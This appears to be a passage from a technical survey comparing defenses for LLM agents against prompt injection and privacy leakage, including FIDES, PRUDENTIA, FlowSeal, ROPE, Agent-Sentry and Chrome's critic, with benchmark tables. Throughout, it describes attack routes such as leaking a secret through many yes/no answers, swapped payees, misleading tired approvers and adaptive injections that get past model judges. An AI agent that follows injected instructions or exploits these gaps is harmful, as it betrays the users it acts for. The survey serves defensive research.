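Microsoft calls its sample policy for posting in a Teams channel an example of robust declassification. The policy requires asking the user only when the agent decided on the post in an untrusted context and some channel members are not yet permitted to read the text.

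In Microsoft's sample call, the post announces that a new model will come out on Friday. Two people are allowed to read that text, but the call as a whole is untrusted, so if the channel has a third member, the user has to decide whether to allow the call. The policy asks the user whenever the number of people who would gain access is at least zero. That condition always holds, so the sample sends every doubtful case to the user, and the policy's rule for denying the call should never apply.

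An injection cannot make the context trusted, so it cannot release anything to new readers without the system first asking the user. It can still cause the agent to propose a post that triggers this question. The release is then robust only if the attacker has not also influenced the user's answer.

The policy treats any release the agent decides on in a trusted context as one the user wanted, but the agent can make mistakes without an attacker. If Alex asks the agent to post a summary in the sales channel and it picks the company-wide channel instead, the policy allows the post.

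### Limiting the type of an answer

A system can also make exceptions automatically for answers that are too small to contain an instruction. Costa and colleagues add a data type to each label in FIDES and order the types by how much information they can carry:

bool ⊑ enum ⊑ string

A bool is a yes or no, an enum is a choice from a fixed list, and a string is free text. Suppose a quarantined model reads an untrusted email and may only answer yes or no. The answer's integrity label is U (untrusted) and its type is bool. A policy can accept (U, bool) for a consequential action but refuse (U, string). Constrained decoding enforces the type by preventing the model from generating anything outside the permitted format.

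FIDES could use this method to create a calendar event only if an email contains a meeting request. The quarantined model first checks whether there is a request, and the planner reads only the yes-or-no result. If the result is yes, a second query extracts the details into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading. In another version, the quarantined model picks from a list of tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or sending an out-of-office reply.

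An answer with k possible values carries at most log₂ k bits, so a yes or no carries at most one bit and a choice from a list of eight carries at most three. An eight-digit number can carry almost 27 bits, which is too little for an instruction in ordinary language but enough to identify the attacker's bank account. Restricting the answer's type keeps new instructions from reaching the planner but does much less to ensure that the answer is correct.

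An attacker can benefit from controlling a single bit if the right decision depends on it. Costa and colleagues argue that a yes or no is unlikely to lead to an injection by itself, which is true if the attacker needs to give the planner new instructions. But if a seller's agent asks a quarantined model whether a customer's message justifies a refund, the customer only needs the answer to be yes. In the calendar example, an attacker who gets a yes may also control the details that the second query extracts, including the list of people to invite.

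Small answers also add up, like the digits of the card number. Sabelfeld and Sands note that repeatedly testing whether a secret equals a guess can eventually reveal the whole secret. Questions that halve the possibilities each time are much faster, and 27 of them would identify any eight-digit number. The join of bool and bool is still bool, so an agent that has read 27 answers has the same type label as one that has read one. A policy would need a separate limit on the number of answers read during the whole task.

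Costa and colleagues left typed answers out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks did not need them. Their results therefore don't show how often a yes-or-no answer would be enough, or how often an attacker could exploit one.

### Asking the user: PRUDENTIA

In February 2026, Kolluri and colleagues presented PRUDENTIA, an agent that can ask the user to endorse data. It uses FIDES's variables, but its planner also receives the label on its own context and the policy for each tool. Before opening a variable, the planner must explain why it needs the contents and list the tool calls it plans to make afterward.

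It can then ask the user to endorse the contents, which keeps the context trusted. If it opens the variable without asking, the context becomes untrusted, and later consequential actions need separate approval.

Kolluri and colleagues compare the options using an email with ten to-do items that each require a consequential action. If the user endorses the email, the agent can complete all ten after one interruption. If the agent opens it without endorsement, the user has to approve ten calls. When no consequential action will follow, asking for endorsement only wastes the user's time. In one AgentDojo run, the user wanted descriptions of the day's appointments and a link for resetting a password. The agent only had to display them, so it opened the variables without endorsement and never interrupted the user.

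To measure how much an agent relies on its user, Kolluri and colleagues count v(τ), the number of calls in a run τ that do not comply with the policy and therefore need a person's decision. They define two metrics:

- **Human-in-the-loop load** is the sum of v(τ) over all the tasks the agent completes.
- **TCR@k**, the task completion rate with at most k interventions, is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with v(τ) ≤ k.

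TCR@0 is the share of tasks an agent completes on its own, and TCR@∞ is the share it completes when a person is always available. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier studies made label-based defenses look worse than they are by comparing their TCR@0 with the TCR@∞ of an undefended agent. With o3-mini, a basic agent that needs approval for every consequential action has a TCR@∞ of 62.5% but a TCR@0 of 24.3%.

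The table compares FIDES and PRUDENTIA on AgentDojo without attacks.

| Model | Agent | TCR@0 | TCR@∞ | Human-in-the-loop load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | FIDES | 50.3% | 56.3% | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o | PRUDENTIA | 42.5% | 61.4% | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | FIDES | 50.1% | 64.3% | 18.8 |
| o3-mini | PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | 69.8% | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | FIDES | 53.2% | 75.7% | 36.8 |
| o4-mini | PRUDENTIA | 59.4% | 73.2% | 19.2 |
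| GPT-5 | FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| GPT-5 | PRUDENTIA | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

PRUDENTIA did best with GPT-5, the most capable of the four models. With GPT-4o, which does not reason before it answers, PRUDENTIA needed more help than FIDES and completed fewer tasks alone. Planning around labels seems to require a fairly strong model, and it also costs more. With GPT-4o, an average banking task cost 3.9 cents with PRUDENTIA and 1.5 cents with FIDES. The load figures also need care, because an agent that fails at difficult tasks avoids the interruptions those tasks would have added.

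Kolluri and colleagues also tested PRUDENTIA on WASP, a benchmark in which an agent uses copies of GitLab and Reddit and attackers plant instructions in issues and posts. Depending on the model and the site, attacks diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, and the agent needed an average of 1.0 to 3.7 approvals per task. No attacks succeeded against PRUDENTIA, and it needed no approvals. Its completion rate was higher than the basic agent's in seven of the eight combinations of model and site and equal in the other. But the user only asks the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never needs to read the untrusted text. The results therefore show the value of hiding text from the planner, but they don't test endorsement.

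PRUDENTIA cannot ask the user to declassify data in general. Kolluri and colleagues left this out because the decision to release private information depends heavily on the situation, which they think approval of individual calls reflects better. Alex might want to send the sales figures to an accountant but not to Marco, and declassifying the figures would allow both. A similar objection applies to endorsement. A user may trust an email for the list of chores but not for the account that should receive the rent.

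### Tired users and misleading requests

Real users may not judge requests as reliably as these tests assume. Wang and colleagues describe users clicking carelessly, which Kolluri and colleagues call confirmation fatigue. Microsoft says that constant approval "erodes vigilance".

Asking the user less often should help, but each answer then matters more. Suppose an attacker adds an eleventh item to the to-do list. A user who endorses the whole list has one chance to notice it, among ten similar items, before the agent acts. A user who approves each call would see the attacker's item as a separate request, perhaps to send money to a stranger, but might be too tired by then to read it. Endorsement scores better on human-in-the-loop load because that metric counts interruptions and doesn't measure how well people judge either kind of request.

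An attacker may also mislead the person who approves calls. In PRUDENTIA, ordinary code determines when a call needs approval, so an injection cannot make the agent skip the approval request. But the request may have to display text the attacker wrote. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of these requests to future work and suggest showing the labels and the origin of the data.

That information is probably more useful for declassification than for endorsement. When a dialog shows that Marco would gain access to the sales figures, Alex knows whether that is acceptable. But a user who sees that an account number came from the December bill may have no idea whether the number is right.

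### Asking a model

A model can make these decisions without tiring or interrupting anyone. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, a privacy defense that uses a model this way. It addresses outsiders who get private information from an agent through ordinary requests, without an injection. In one attack, an outsider shares a page that mixes true and invented facts about someone's health and asks the agent to delete the wrong entries. The agent writes nothing private, but the entries it leaves reveal which facts are true.

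FlowSeal keeps a list of protected records and tracks which ones the agent has read. Code outside the agent intercepts every call that writes or shares data. If the destination is neither approved nor banned, a separate model receives the relevant records and the proposed output, and answers SAFE or BLOCKED. It does not see the conversation, so an outsider cannot persuade it directly. (Shim and colleagues write that FIDES, by contrast, leaves all policy enforcement to the language model. That is a mistake, since in Costa and colleagues' design ordinary code compares the labels before each tool call.)

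The deletion attack leaked 75.6% of the sensitive items when the defense was a prompt requiring the agent to follow a strict consent procedure, and 2.3% with FlowSeal. The leak rate for another attack, which asks the agent to fill in its part of a shared document, fell from 52.2% to 0.5%. Agents with FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the 75.9% completed with the best defense in the comparison.

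Much of this balance depends on the model that checks the output. When Shim and colleagues replaced its answer with a constant BLOCKED, the shared-document attack leaked 1.3%, but the agent completed no harmless tasks, partly because the simulated owners of the data ignored every request for consent. With a constant SAFE, the agent completed 79.4% of the tasks and leaked 24.9%. Their proof that FlowSeal protects confidentiality does not cover errors by this model, which sometimes misses a secret that the agent has paraphrased. They also exclude prompt injection from their threat model, although an injection might shape the proposed output that the checking model reads.

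*Agent libOS* is stricter about such models. They may veto a release or refer it to someone else, but they may not allow one. A mistake can cause an unnecessary interruption or fail to stop a bad release, but it cannot override the other rules. However, a model with only these powers can never relax a label, which was the reason for consulting it.

FlowSeal's model also checks only whether the output reveals anything from a protected record, not whether a release is proper. If it works correctly, it approves only text that never needed protection, so it corrects overcautious labels, much as Sightline and RTBAS do. When someone should receive a protected fact, FlowSeal leaves the decision to the owner. In tests where the owner would have consented, FlowSeal delivered only 32.7% of the requested items, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for the other defenses, mainly because the agent asked for consent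 less often.

### Why exceptions depend on what the user wanted

Sabelfeld and Sands considered adding "why" to their four questions but left it out because the reasons for a release depend on the application, and developers should settle them before writing any code. That works for a program that reports average salaries, which has the same purpose every time it runs, but an agent gets a new purpose with each request.

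Suppose one user asks an agent to pay the December bill. Another asks it only to summarize the bill, but an injection makes the agent propose the same payment. The file, the tool, the account number and all the labels can be identical in both cases. No rule that uses only those facts can allow the first payment and block the second, so a rule for making exceptions has to consider whether the payment fits the user's request, which is the question intent comparison tries to answer.

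Software can endorse a bill after verifying the sender's signature, or allow payments to anyone on a saved list, but neither check shows that the user wants to pay. A valid signature proves that the electricity company sent the bill, but the user may have wanted only a summary. Typed answers, such as a yes or no, have the same limit. Before a policy lets an outsider's answer decide something, someone has to judge that the user would accept this.

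A person who makes the exception compares the action with their own intentions and may know things the request left out. When a model makes it instead, the model acts as a judge, like Task Shield or AlignmentCheck, and the untrusted data it reads may mislead it as well as the agent. Deriving rules from the request before the agent reads anything avoids this risk, but only for exceptions that are predictable from the request.

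Labels still make the judge's work easier. Kanniwadi and Myers prove that, for programs that pass their checker, an attacker who can interfere at any point has no more power than one who can interfere only where the program relaxes a label. A reviewer can therefore concentrate on those places. The proof covers programs in a small language, not agents that plan with a language model, but reliable labels could offer a similar advantage for such agents. The judge would review a few exceptions instead of every action, and the labels would show where the data came from.

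## Using the user's request to set provenance rules

A request often identifies whose information the agent should act on. A user who asks an agent to follow Alice's email has accepted Alice as a source, at least for that task. In August 2026, Ma and colleagues presented ROPE, which turns such choices into rules before the agent reads any outside content. The rules specify which sources may supply each argument of a tool call, and ordinary code checks each call against them. Conseca also bases its policy on trusted information, but its patterns describe only what a value looks like, so they cannot distinguish between two account numbers in the same format.

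### Rules for sensitive arguments

ROPE needs a table of sensitive parameters, which are the arguments through which a value supplied by an attacker could cause harm. Ma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 read the tool descriptions, list every state-changing tool and give each sensitive parameter a default rule. The researchers then reviewed the table and kept it fixed throughout their tests.

| Rule | Values it accepts | Example of a parameter with this default |
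|---|---|---|
| PROMPT | Values in the request or the user's own identity | A new password |
| SOURCED | The same, plus values from a source the user named | The recipient of a payment or an email |
| RECORD | Values in the request or identity, plus the user's own records | The order to refund |
| DEST | File paths outside credential and system folders, unless the request names one | Where to save a download |
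| EXPLICIT | None | The repository to delete |
| CONST or ONEOF | One fixed value, or any from a fixed set | None (set for particular tasks) |
| FREE | Any value | None (set for particular tasks) |

ROPE never blocks read-only tools, and it ignores arguments that are not in the table. For send_money in the banking suite, the table lists only the recipient. An injection that multiplies the amount by ten would therefore pass if the money goes to an accepted payee.

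### The router and the trust anchors

At the start of each task, a language model called the router reads the request, the table and some facts the platform holds about the user, such as their email address and contacts. It reads nothing that the agent retrieves. It then lists the sources the user named and changes any default rule that doesn't suit the task.

For example, if the user asks for a repository to be transferred to the account bobolive, the router can require the new owner to be bobolive. If the user asks the agent to set up the meeting Carol described in her email, the router lists Carol's address as a source and lets the event's title come from her message. The router adds no source for the phrase "my inbox", because anyone can send email to an inbox.

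ROPE accepts values from three places, which Ma and colleagues call trust anchors:

- **T1** is the request itself and the user's identity as the platform records it.
- **T2** is content from an authenticated source that the user named.
- **T3** is the user's own authoritative records, such as the platform's log of completed orders.

A trust anchor must have integrity, meaning that nobody can forge the origin of its values, and the user must have authorized its use. A signed advertisement, for example, has integrity, but the user never asked the agent to act on it.

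The rules stay the same during the task, but the accepted text grows as the agent reads more from these sources. This lets the agent discover values and change its plan. ROPE checked only the destination folder, so it allowed the agent to copy the repository as John's email instructed, a step DRIFT had refused.

### Labeling content and matching values

The origin labeler, which is code outside the agent, sorts each tool result when it arrives. It uses the platform's metadata and the structure of the tool's output, never the meaning of the text. An email from a verified sender on the router's list goes into T2. In an order history, the user's order numbers go into T3, but the sellers' product descriptions do not. If the labeler cannot trace a file or web page to an authenticated author, it treats the content as one untrusted block, even if the user named that file or page.

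Let Cₜ(a) be the texts under anchor a at step t, and let A(m) be the anchors that rule m accepts. For PROMPT, SOURCED and RECORD, the accepted values are

Admₜ(m) = {v : v occurs whole in some text c ∈ Cₜ(a), where a ∈ A(m)}.

ROPE allows a call only if every sensitive argument has an accepted value. If an argument is a list of recipients, each recipient must be accepted. A value "occurs whole" in a trusted text if the neighboring characters do not extend it. The domain evil.com does not match a trusted text that contains notevil.com, and attacker/victim-repo does not match a text that contains only victim-repo.

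The check shows only that a value appears in an accepted source, not where the agent got it. This avoids label creep, because an account number the user typed stays acceptable after the agent reads a stranger's email.

Matching also misses implicit flows. In the conditional payment, the user types the account number and the amount, but the December bill's status determines whether the agent pays. SPA rejects this payment, but ROPE would allow it.

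### The December bill and a named sender

In the original December bill task, the default rule for the recipient is SOURCED. The user named a file, but the file has no authenticated author, so all of its text is untrusted, and ROPE refuses payments to both the genuine payee and the attacker. If the router changed the rule to FREE, ROPE would allow both payments.

A different request can separate the electricity company's account number from an attacker's. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the bill emailed from the company's billing address. The router lists that address, and the labeler accepts messages the platform has verified as coming from it. The account number in the company's message passes, but a number that appears only in an attacker's email fails, even if the email claims to be from the company. A request to pay the same account as last month could instead use RECORD, once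 the agent has read the payment history.

Ma and colleagues report that ROPE also succeeded on the request to summarize Lily's shared document, for which DRIFT's planner had made up an email address. ROPE's router identified Lily and the shared drive as sources. The download link and Lily's real address came from those sources, so the agent could fetch the document and send her the summary.

Authentication identifies who sent a message, but the sender may not have written all of it. If Lily forwarded a stranger's email, the platform would attribute the whole message to her, and ROPE could accept a link the stranger had written.

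### What ROPE guarantees

Ma and colleagues call a parameter origin-guarded if its rule for the task is PROMPT, SOURCED or RECORD. They prove two propositions about these parameters, the second of which also covers the other sensitive parameters.

**Origin soundness** means that every value ROPE accepts for an origin-guarded parameter occurs in the request, the user's identity, content from a named source or the user's own records. This holds however the agent behaves, provided three assumptions are true:

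- **Origin integrity (A1).** The platform identifies the authors of named sources and the user's records correctly.
- **Record integrity (A2).** The trusted records contain only values of trusted origin when ROPE checks a call.
- **Complete enumeration (A3).** The table includes every state-changing tool and every parameter that can cause harm.

The agent's own actions can break the assumption about records. If the agent saved an attacker's account number as a payee, the number might count as the user's own data in a later payment. Ma and colleagues prove that ROPE prevents this if each value written to a trusted field either comes from the platform or has passed a rule at least as strict as every rule that may later use it.

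**Paraphrase invariance** means that rewording untrusted text cannot change ROPE's decision about a given value. This property requires only the first assumption. If two runs have the same request and differ only in untrusted text, the router sets the same rules and the accepted texts are identical, so ROPE makes the same decision about the same proposed value. Rewording can still change which calls the agent proposes.

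Neither proposition shows that an accepted value is the right one. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay Anna the amount she requested and email Ben a receipt, and each has sent a message containing an account number. An injection could cause the agent to pay Ben instead, and the payment would pass the provenance check because his account number comes from a source the user named.

Ma and colleagues argue that such harm is limited because an attacker can redirect the action only to another accepted value. That limit offers little protection if Ben is the attacker. ROPE also rejects a value that the agent has worked out correctly if it doesn't appear word for word in an accepted source.

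### How much the router matters

Ma and colleagues replaced the router with fixed policies to measure its contribution. The table shows the results on AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini as the agent.

| Policy | Clean utility | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Every value must come from the request | 18.3% | 0.0% |
| The default rules apply to every task | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Any value found in the environment is acceptable | 35.0% | 30.6% |
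| The router sets the rules for each task | 36.7% | 0.3% |

The router let the agent complete 22 of the 60 tasks, compared with 15 under the defaults, with almost no loss of security. Most of the gain probably came from identifying named sources, because Opus 4.8 loosened only two rules across the 60 tasks and tightened 16.

Weaker routers loosened more rules. Gemini 3 Flash loosened 67, and attacks succeeded in 5.8% of cases. The smaller gpt-oss-20b and GPT-4o-mini loosened 17 and 16 rules, with attack success rates of 1.7% and 1.6%, respectively. Clean utility with these three routers was only 20.0% to 23.3%, lower than with the default rules and no router.

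A deployment can limit the damage by ignoring any change that makes a rule looser than its default. This reduced the ASR to zero with every router, but it lowered the three weaker routers' clean utility to between 15.0% and 18.3%. ROPE can therefore protect against a router's overly loose rules, but it needs a capable router to be useful.

### Where ROPE fails

In tests by Ma and colleagues, attacks using a fixed template succeeded in 51 of 3,407 cases across both benchmarks. They examined all 51 and found that in 23, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, such as a recommendation for the attacker's hotel, and involved no tool call.

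In another 21 cases, the agent sent harmful content to an accepted recipient. In one Slack task, the user asked the agent to send Alice a summary of an article. The article contained an instruction to send her a link, and the agent did so before sending the summary. ROPE accepted Alice as a recipient because the user had named her, and it does not check the text of a message.

In the remaining seven, the user had let content an attacker could write entirely determine a sensitive value. None of the 51 contradicts the origin guarantee, because the harmful part was never an origin-guarded argument.

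The agents also failed 215 of 411 tasks with no attack present. ROPE had denied at least one call in 96 of these failures. Of the other 119, 100 also failed without a defense. The 96 failures with denials fall into three groups:

- In 83, the only source of a legitimate value was content an attacker could write.
- In 10, the value's wording differed from the accepted wording, such as an event title the agent had rephrased.
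- In three, the agent tried to log in with a username from an email, but the rule required it to come from the request.

A denial does not prove that ROPE caused the failure, since some of these tasks might have failed anyway.

The refused electricity bill belongs to the group of 83. The agent visited the company's website, entered the user's account email, downloaded the bill and proposed paying 1,810 to the account number on it. The labeler could not attribute the bill's text to an authenticated author. An attacker's replacement number would have come from the same untrusted block, so ROPE had no evidence for accepting the company's number and refusing the attacker's.

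Ma and colleagues suggest that platforms could make more sources usable by verifying signatures on their content. A more specific request would also help. Otherwise, a model would have to decide whether to trust the bill by interpreting what the user meant, which ROPE deliberately avoids when it checks a call.

### Other ways to combine the checks

One version of Agent-Sentry starts with past behavior and uses intent only for unclear cases. Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues build graphs from records of normal and attacked runs. The graphs show which tools the agent used before each action and whether each argument came from the request or from a tool's output. Agent-Sentry allows a pattern found only in normal runs and blocks one found only in attacked runs. If a pattern appears in both or neither, a language model judges whether the action fits the request. This judge receives no retrieved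 text, unlike the one that read excerpts from bills.txt.

On 6,733 recorded runs, this design allowed 94.61% of normal runs and missed 9.46% of attacks. The judge alone allowed 90.96% and missed 19.00%. These figures are somewhat favorable because the graphs were built from the same runs used in the test. With graphs built from half the runs, Agent-Sentry allowed only 79.55% of normal runs and missed 7.49% of attacks. On AgentDojo, it lowered the ASR from 47.69% to 3.70%, while clean utility fell from 77.32% to 76.30%.

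More examples of normal behavior slightly increased the share of missed attacks. Some patterns that had appeared only in attacks also appeared in the new normal examples, so they went to the judge. In the banking domain, this overlap was so common that 61.56% of runs followed a pattern the graphs could not classify. A swapped payee in the December bill would also fit a normal pattern, since the agent reads a file and pays an account found in it. The judge would then have to decide without an account number to compare.

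ProvenanceGuard uses "provenance" in a different sense. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, look for evidence that justifies an action, whether or not it comes from a trusted source. They designed ProvenanceGuard for misunderstandings in ordinary use, not for prompt injection. Before each consequential action, a language model checks three things in order:

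1. The tool must suit the agent's current subtask. If the user wants to request $30 from Daniel, the agent should not use a tool that sends him money.
2. Every argument that should come from the context must have support in the request or an earlier tool result. An amount of $300 would fail.
3. The context must support only one action. If the user says only to "handle" a payment request, the agent could pay or decline, so it should ask.

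The third check withholds the proposed action from the model, which makes the model less likely to rationalize the agent's choice. ProvenanceGuard blocks the call if any check fails.

She and her colleagues compared ProvenanceGuard with using a single prompt to have a model judge the action. Across 11 models, ProvenanceGuard missed 2.1% of errors on tasks chosen for vague or incomplete requests, compared with 44.3% for the single prompt. On a set of office tasks, it missed 18.7%, compared with 32.4%. When an agent was completing an office task correctly, ProvenanceGuard intervened in 13.0% of runs, compared with 31.2% for the single prompt. On the 34 properly aligned runs from the vaguer tasks, it intervened more often, at 14.5% compared with 10.9%. That difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was small.

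These results do not show protection against injection. A swapped account number counts as supported because it appears in the bill, and the check does not verify who wrote the bill. The subtask also comes from the agent's own plan, which an injection may have changed. If an attacker left the genuine number in place and added another, the third check might find two possible payments and stop, but it would find only one if the attacker replaced the genuine number.

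*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, investigates attacks after they have happened. It starts with a suspicious tool call that someone has found in an agent's logs. A language model uses the agent's recorded reasoning to connect tool calls with the information that led to them, then compares each call with the actions, targets and conditions that the user's request authorized. If the request is to pay the bill in bill.txt, for example, the file may supply the payee and the amount but may not add new tasks.

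AgentTracer traces unauthorized calls back to their source. If the source is outside content, it reports an injection; otherwise, it treats the call as a possible mistake by the agent. This resembles Siu and colleagues' definition, which requires an injection to fail both the intent and the source conditions. AgentTracer should flag an added payment but would probably miss a swapped payee, because the request allows the file to supply the payee.

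In tests on 600 logged attacks mixed with 9,000 ordinary tool calls, AgentTracer found where the injection entered in 94.17% of cases. On average, 93.56% of the calls it included in a reconstructed attack were part of that attack. In a separate test of 100 attacks, it located 91% of the injections. That fell to 64% when a model judged each call against the request without the structured authorization. In another test on attack-free runs, it wrongly flagged 3.52% of legitimate steps. Yao and colleagues note that the method works less well without the agent's recorded reasoning.

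| Design | What comes first | What comes next | How it settles conflicts | Likely result for a swapped payee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROPE | A model sets source rules from the request | Code matches values against accepted sources | The source rule decides | Refused, along with the genuine payee |
| Agent-Sentry | Code compares the action with past runs | A model checks unclear cases against the request | Clear patterns decide, and the model decides the rest | Depends on a judge with no number to compare |
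| ProvenanceGuard | A model checks the choice of tool | A model checks the evidence and the alternatives | Any failed check blocks the call | Allowed if the bill contains only one account |
| AgentTracer | A model traces what led to each call | A model compares calls with the request | Reports an injection only if a call is unauthorized and traces to outside content | Not reported |

### Chrome's critic and origin sets

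Google uses both kinds of check in Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the User Alignment Critic, which compares metadata about each proposed action with the user's goal. If the critic rejects an action, the agent can try another plan. After repeated failures, control can return to the user.

Chrome combines the critic with Agent Origin Sets, which limit the sites an agent can use during a task. (An origin is roughly a website's address.) A separate gating function decides which sites are relevant, also without reading untrusted content. The design has two sets:

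- **Read-only origins** can supply content to the agent.
- **Read-writable origins** also allow the agent to click and type.

The critic and the origin limits can each stop an action. For purchases, payments and messages, the agent also tries to pause for the user's permission or ask the user to finish the step. Separate code restricts the web addresses the model generates to known public ones, to keep private data from leaking through links.

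The first version tracked only the read-writable set, so it did not fully separate reading from acting. In August 2026, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) described the critic and the restriction to relevant sites as part of Chrome's auto browse feature, along with human approval for high-stakes actions. The post does not mention separate read-only and read-writable sets.

Origin sets are a much coarser form of provenance than ROPE's labels. Parker lists user reviews among the possible sources of injections, but a malicious review can be on the same site as the product the user wants. The origin check accepts both, and the critic cannot read the page to tell them apart. Google's two accounts give no attack success or task completion rates. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, from the University of Washington, demonstrates cross-site data theft in ChatGPT Atlas and reports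 that Chrome with Gemini also has the preconditions for it if an injection succeeds.

### Requiring intent, authority and resistance together

Li and Zhao argued in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (June 2026) that a safe action must meet three conditions at once. Let i be what the user wants, A the authority the user has granted, and auth(a) the authority that an action a uses.

- **Competence:** C(a) = 1 if a accomplishes i.
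- **Restraint:** R(a) = 1 if auth(a) ⊆ A.
- **Resistance:** B(a) = 1 if no malicious request or injected instruction controls a.

The action is safe only if

C(a) ∧ R(a) ∧ B(a) = 1.

An agent shows poor competence when it refuses a harmless task, and poor restraint when it uses access to a whole account to complete a task that needs only a single folder. Li and Zhao argue that the text a model reads doesn't include the granted authority or the source of an instruction, so training cannot produce safe actions and software outside the model must enforce the limits. Their claim about authority seems too strong, since a request usually states some of the user's authority. But requests seldom list every limit, and code can enforce a limit without relying on the model's judgment.

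Requiring all three conditions closes the gap in Siu and colleagues' formula, which lets the recipe page determine which payment card is used because buying the ingredients serves the user's goal. The purchase fails Li and Zhao's rule because the user never delegated that choice to the page. The oven temperature also comes from the page, but following it should be safe, so resistance depends on which decisions the user delegated, not on whether outside text had any influence. This makes the second and third conditions hard to check separately.

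None of the designs fully enforces all three:

- **ROPE** enforces restraint and resistance for the values in its table, but it does not check whether the action accomplishes the task. An injection could cause a second payment to an accepted payee. The agent may also read a whole mailbox when it needs one message, because read-only calls always pass.
- **Agent-Sentry** treats past patterns and a model's judgment as evidence of all three, but attacks that resemble normal behavior can still succeed.
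- **ProvenanceGuard** mainly checks competence and whether the agent has assumed too much about the request. Its tests exclude attackers.
- **AgentTracer** examines authority and outside influence together, but only after the agent has acted.
- **Chrome** addresses all three with the critic, site limits and user approval. However, its site limits do not separate trusted text from untrusted text on the same page.

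Adding a judge to ROPE could make it more secure, since a judge that read the message to Alice might detect that the user had asked for a summary, not an unexplained link. If the judge could only block calls, though, ROPE would still refuse the same legitimate payments. If it could override refusals, a convincing fake bill might lead it to approve the attacker's account. To handle the electricity bill, the defense needs better evidence about the account number, such as the company's verified signature on the bill. The request would establish that the user wanted to pay, and the signature would let ROPE accept the company's number while still refusing an attacker's substitute.

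## What the agent benchmarks show

An attack success rate (ASR) depends on the model, the attack, the tasks and the rule for counting a success. Shi and colleagues measured an ASR of 1.0% for Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, while another group measured 14.6% on AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini. Both results can be right, so a ranking of defenses means little unless the same people tested them all on the same model, tasks and attacks.

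### Fixed and adaptive attacks on AgentDojo

Tests with fixed attacks have made defenses look stronger than they were before. Narisetty and colleagues describe twelve published defenses, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Attackers who adapted to the defenses then succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Those defenses relied on prompting, training or filtering, and none restricted the agent's actions from outside, so the result doesn't directly apply to plans, labels and source rules.

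In *AutoDojo*, Ma and colleagues tested ten defenses of both kinds with five models on AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel suites, which together have 57 user tasks and 389 attack cases. The static attack is AgentDojo's standard template. The adaptive attack has six rounds to improve each injection against the defended agent. The table gives the results for two of the models.

| Model | Defense | Clean utility | ASR, static attack | ASR, adaptive attack |
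|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | None | 77.2% | 6.9% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Progent | 73.7% | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | DRIFT | 50.9% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | CaMeL | 52.6% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
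| GPT-5.4-mini | ROPE | 66.7% | 0.5% | 1.8% |

With GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 15 of 57 tasks, compared with 38 without a defense. Progent reduced the number of completed tasks by two and ROPE by four, but both let some attacks through.

DRIFT's ASR more than doubled under the adaptive attack, both here and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where it rose from 3.9% to 9.0%. *AutoDojo* links the rise to DRIFT's use of a language model to find instructions that conflict with the request, since a reworded injection can get past that model. CaMeL and ROPE check where a value came from, which rewording does not change.

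Against ROPE on GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded 4.4% of the time, slightly less often than the static attack at 6.4%. Ma and colleagues required the adaptive attack to produce a new injection even when the standard template worked better. A real attacker could just use the template and expect a success rate of at least 6.4% in this test.

The adaptive figures for Progent and DRIFT are probably too low for another reason. To save money, Ma and colleagues developed the injections against versions of these defenses with a cheaper helper model than the one used in the final test. They also gave four earlier automated attacks the same number of trials, and at least one did better against DRIFT than their own.

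CaMeL's utility was twice as high with GPT-5.4-mini as with GPT-4o-mini, mostly because of the travel suite. With CaMeL, GPT-5.4-mini completed 70% of the travel tasks, as many as it did with no defense, while GPT-4o-mini completed 10%. A better model can write a better program in advance, but it cannot know what a message will contain before the program reads it. In the Slack suite, where Costa and colleagues classify nine of the 21 tasks as data dependent, GPT-5.4-mini completed 42.9% of tasks with CaMeL and 95.2% without it.

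### Results by kind of request

Under the static attack with no defense, the ASR for GPT-4o-mini was 87.5% on action-open requests, 63.9% on parameter-open ones and 43.3% on fully specified ones. Filters that look for malicious text reduced all three figures, but the gap between request types returned under the adaptive attack. PIGuard, one of these filters, let through 54.2% of attacks on action-open requests and 17.3% on fully specified ones.

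Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the ASR at or below 11% for every kind of request on the three models in *AutoDojo*'s main comparison. Progent and DRIFT achieve much of this by permitting only tools that read data on many action-open requests, so the agent cannot carry out the attacker's instructions or the user's.

AgentDojo has only 24 attack cases with action-open requests in these suites, so one success changes the success rate by about four percentage points. AgentDyn has 114 such cases. The table shows results for the adaptive attack on AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini.

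| Defense | Clean utility, all tasks | ASR, action-open | ASR, parameter-open | ASR, fully specified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 81.6% | 69.4% | 26.1% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 15.8% | 14.2% | 7.9% |
| DRIFT | 18.3% | 14.0% | 8.5% | 1.8% |
| ROPE | 43.3% | 3.5% | 3.6% | 1.2% |

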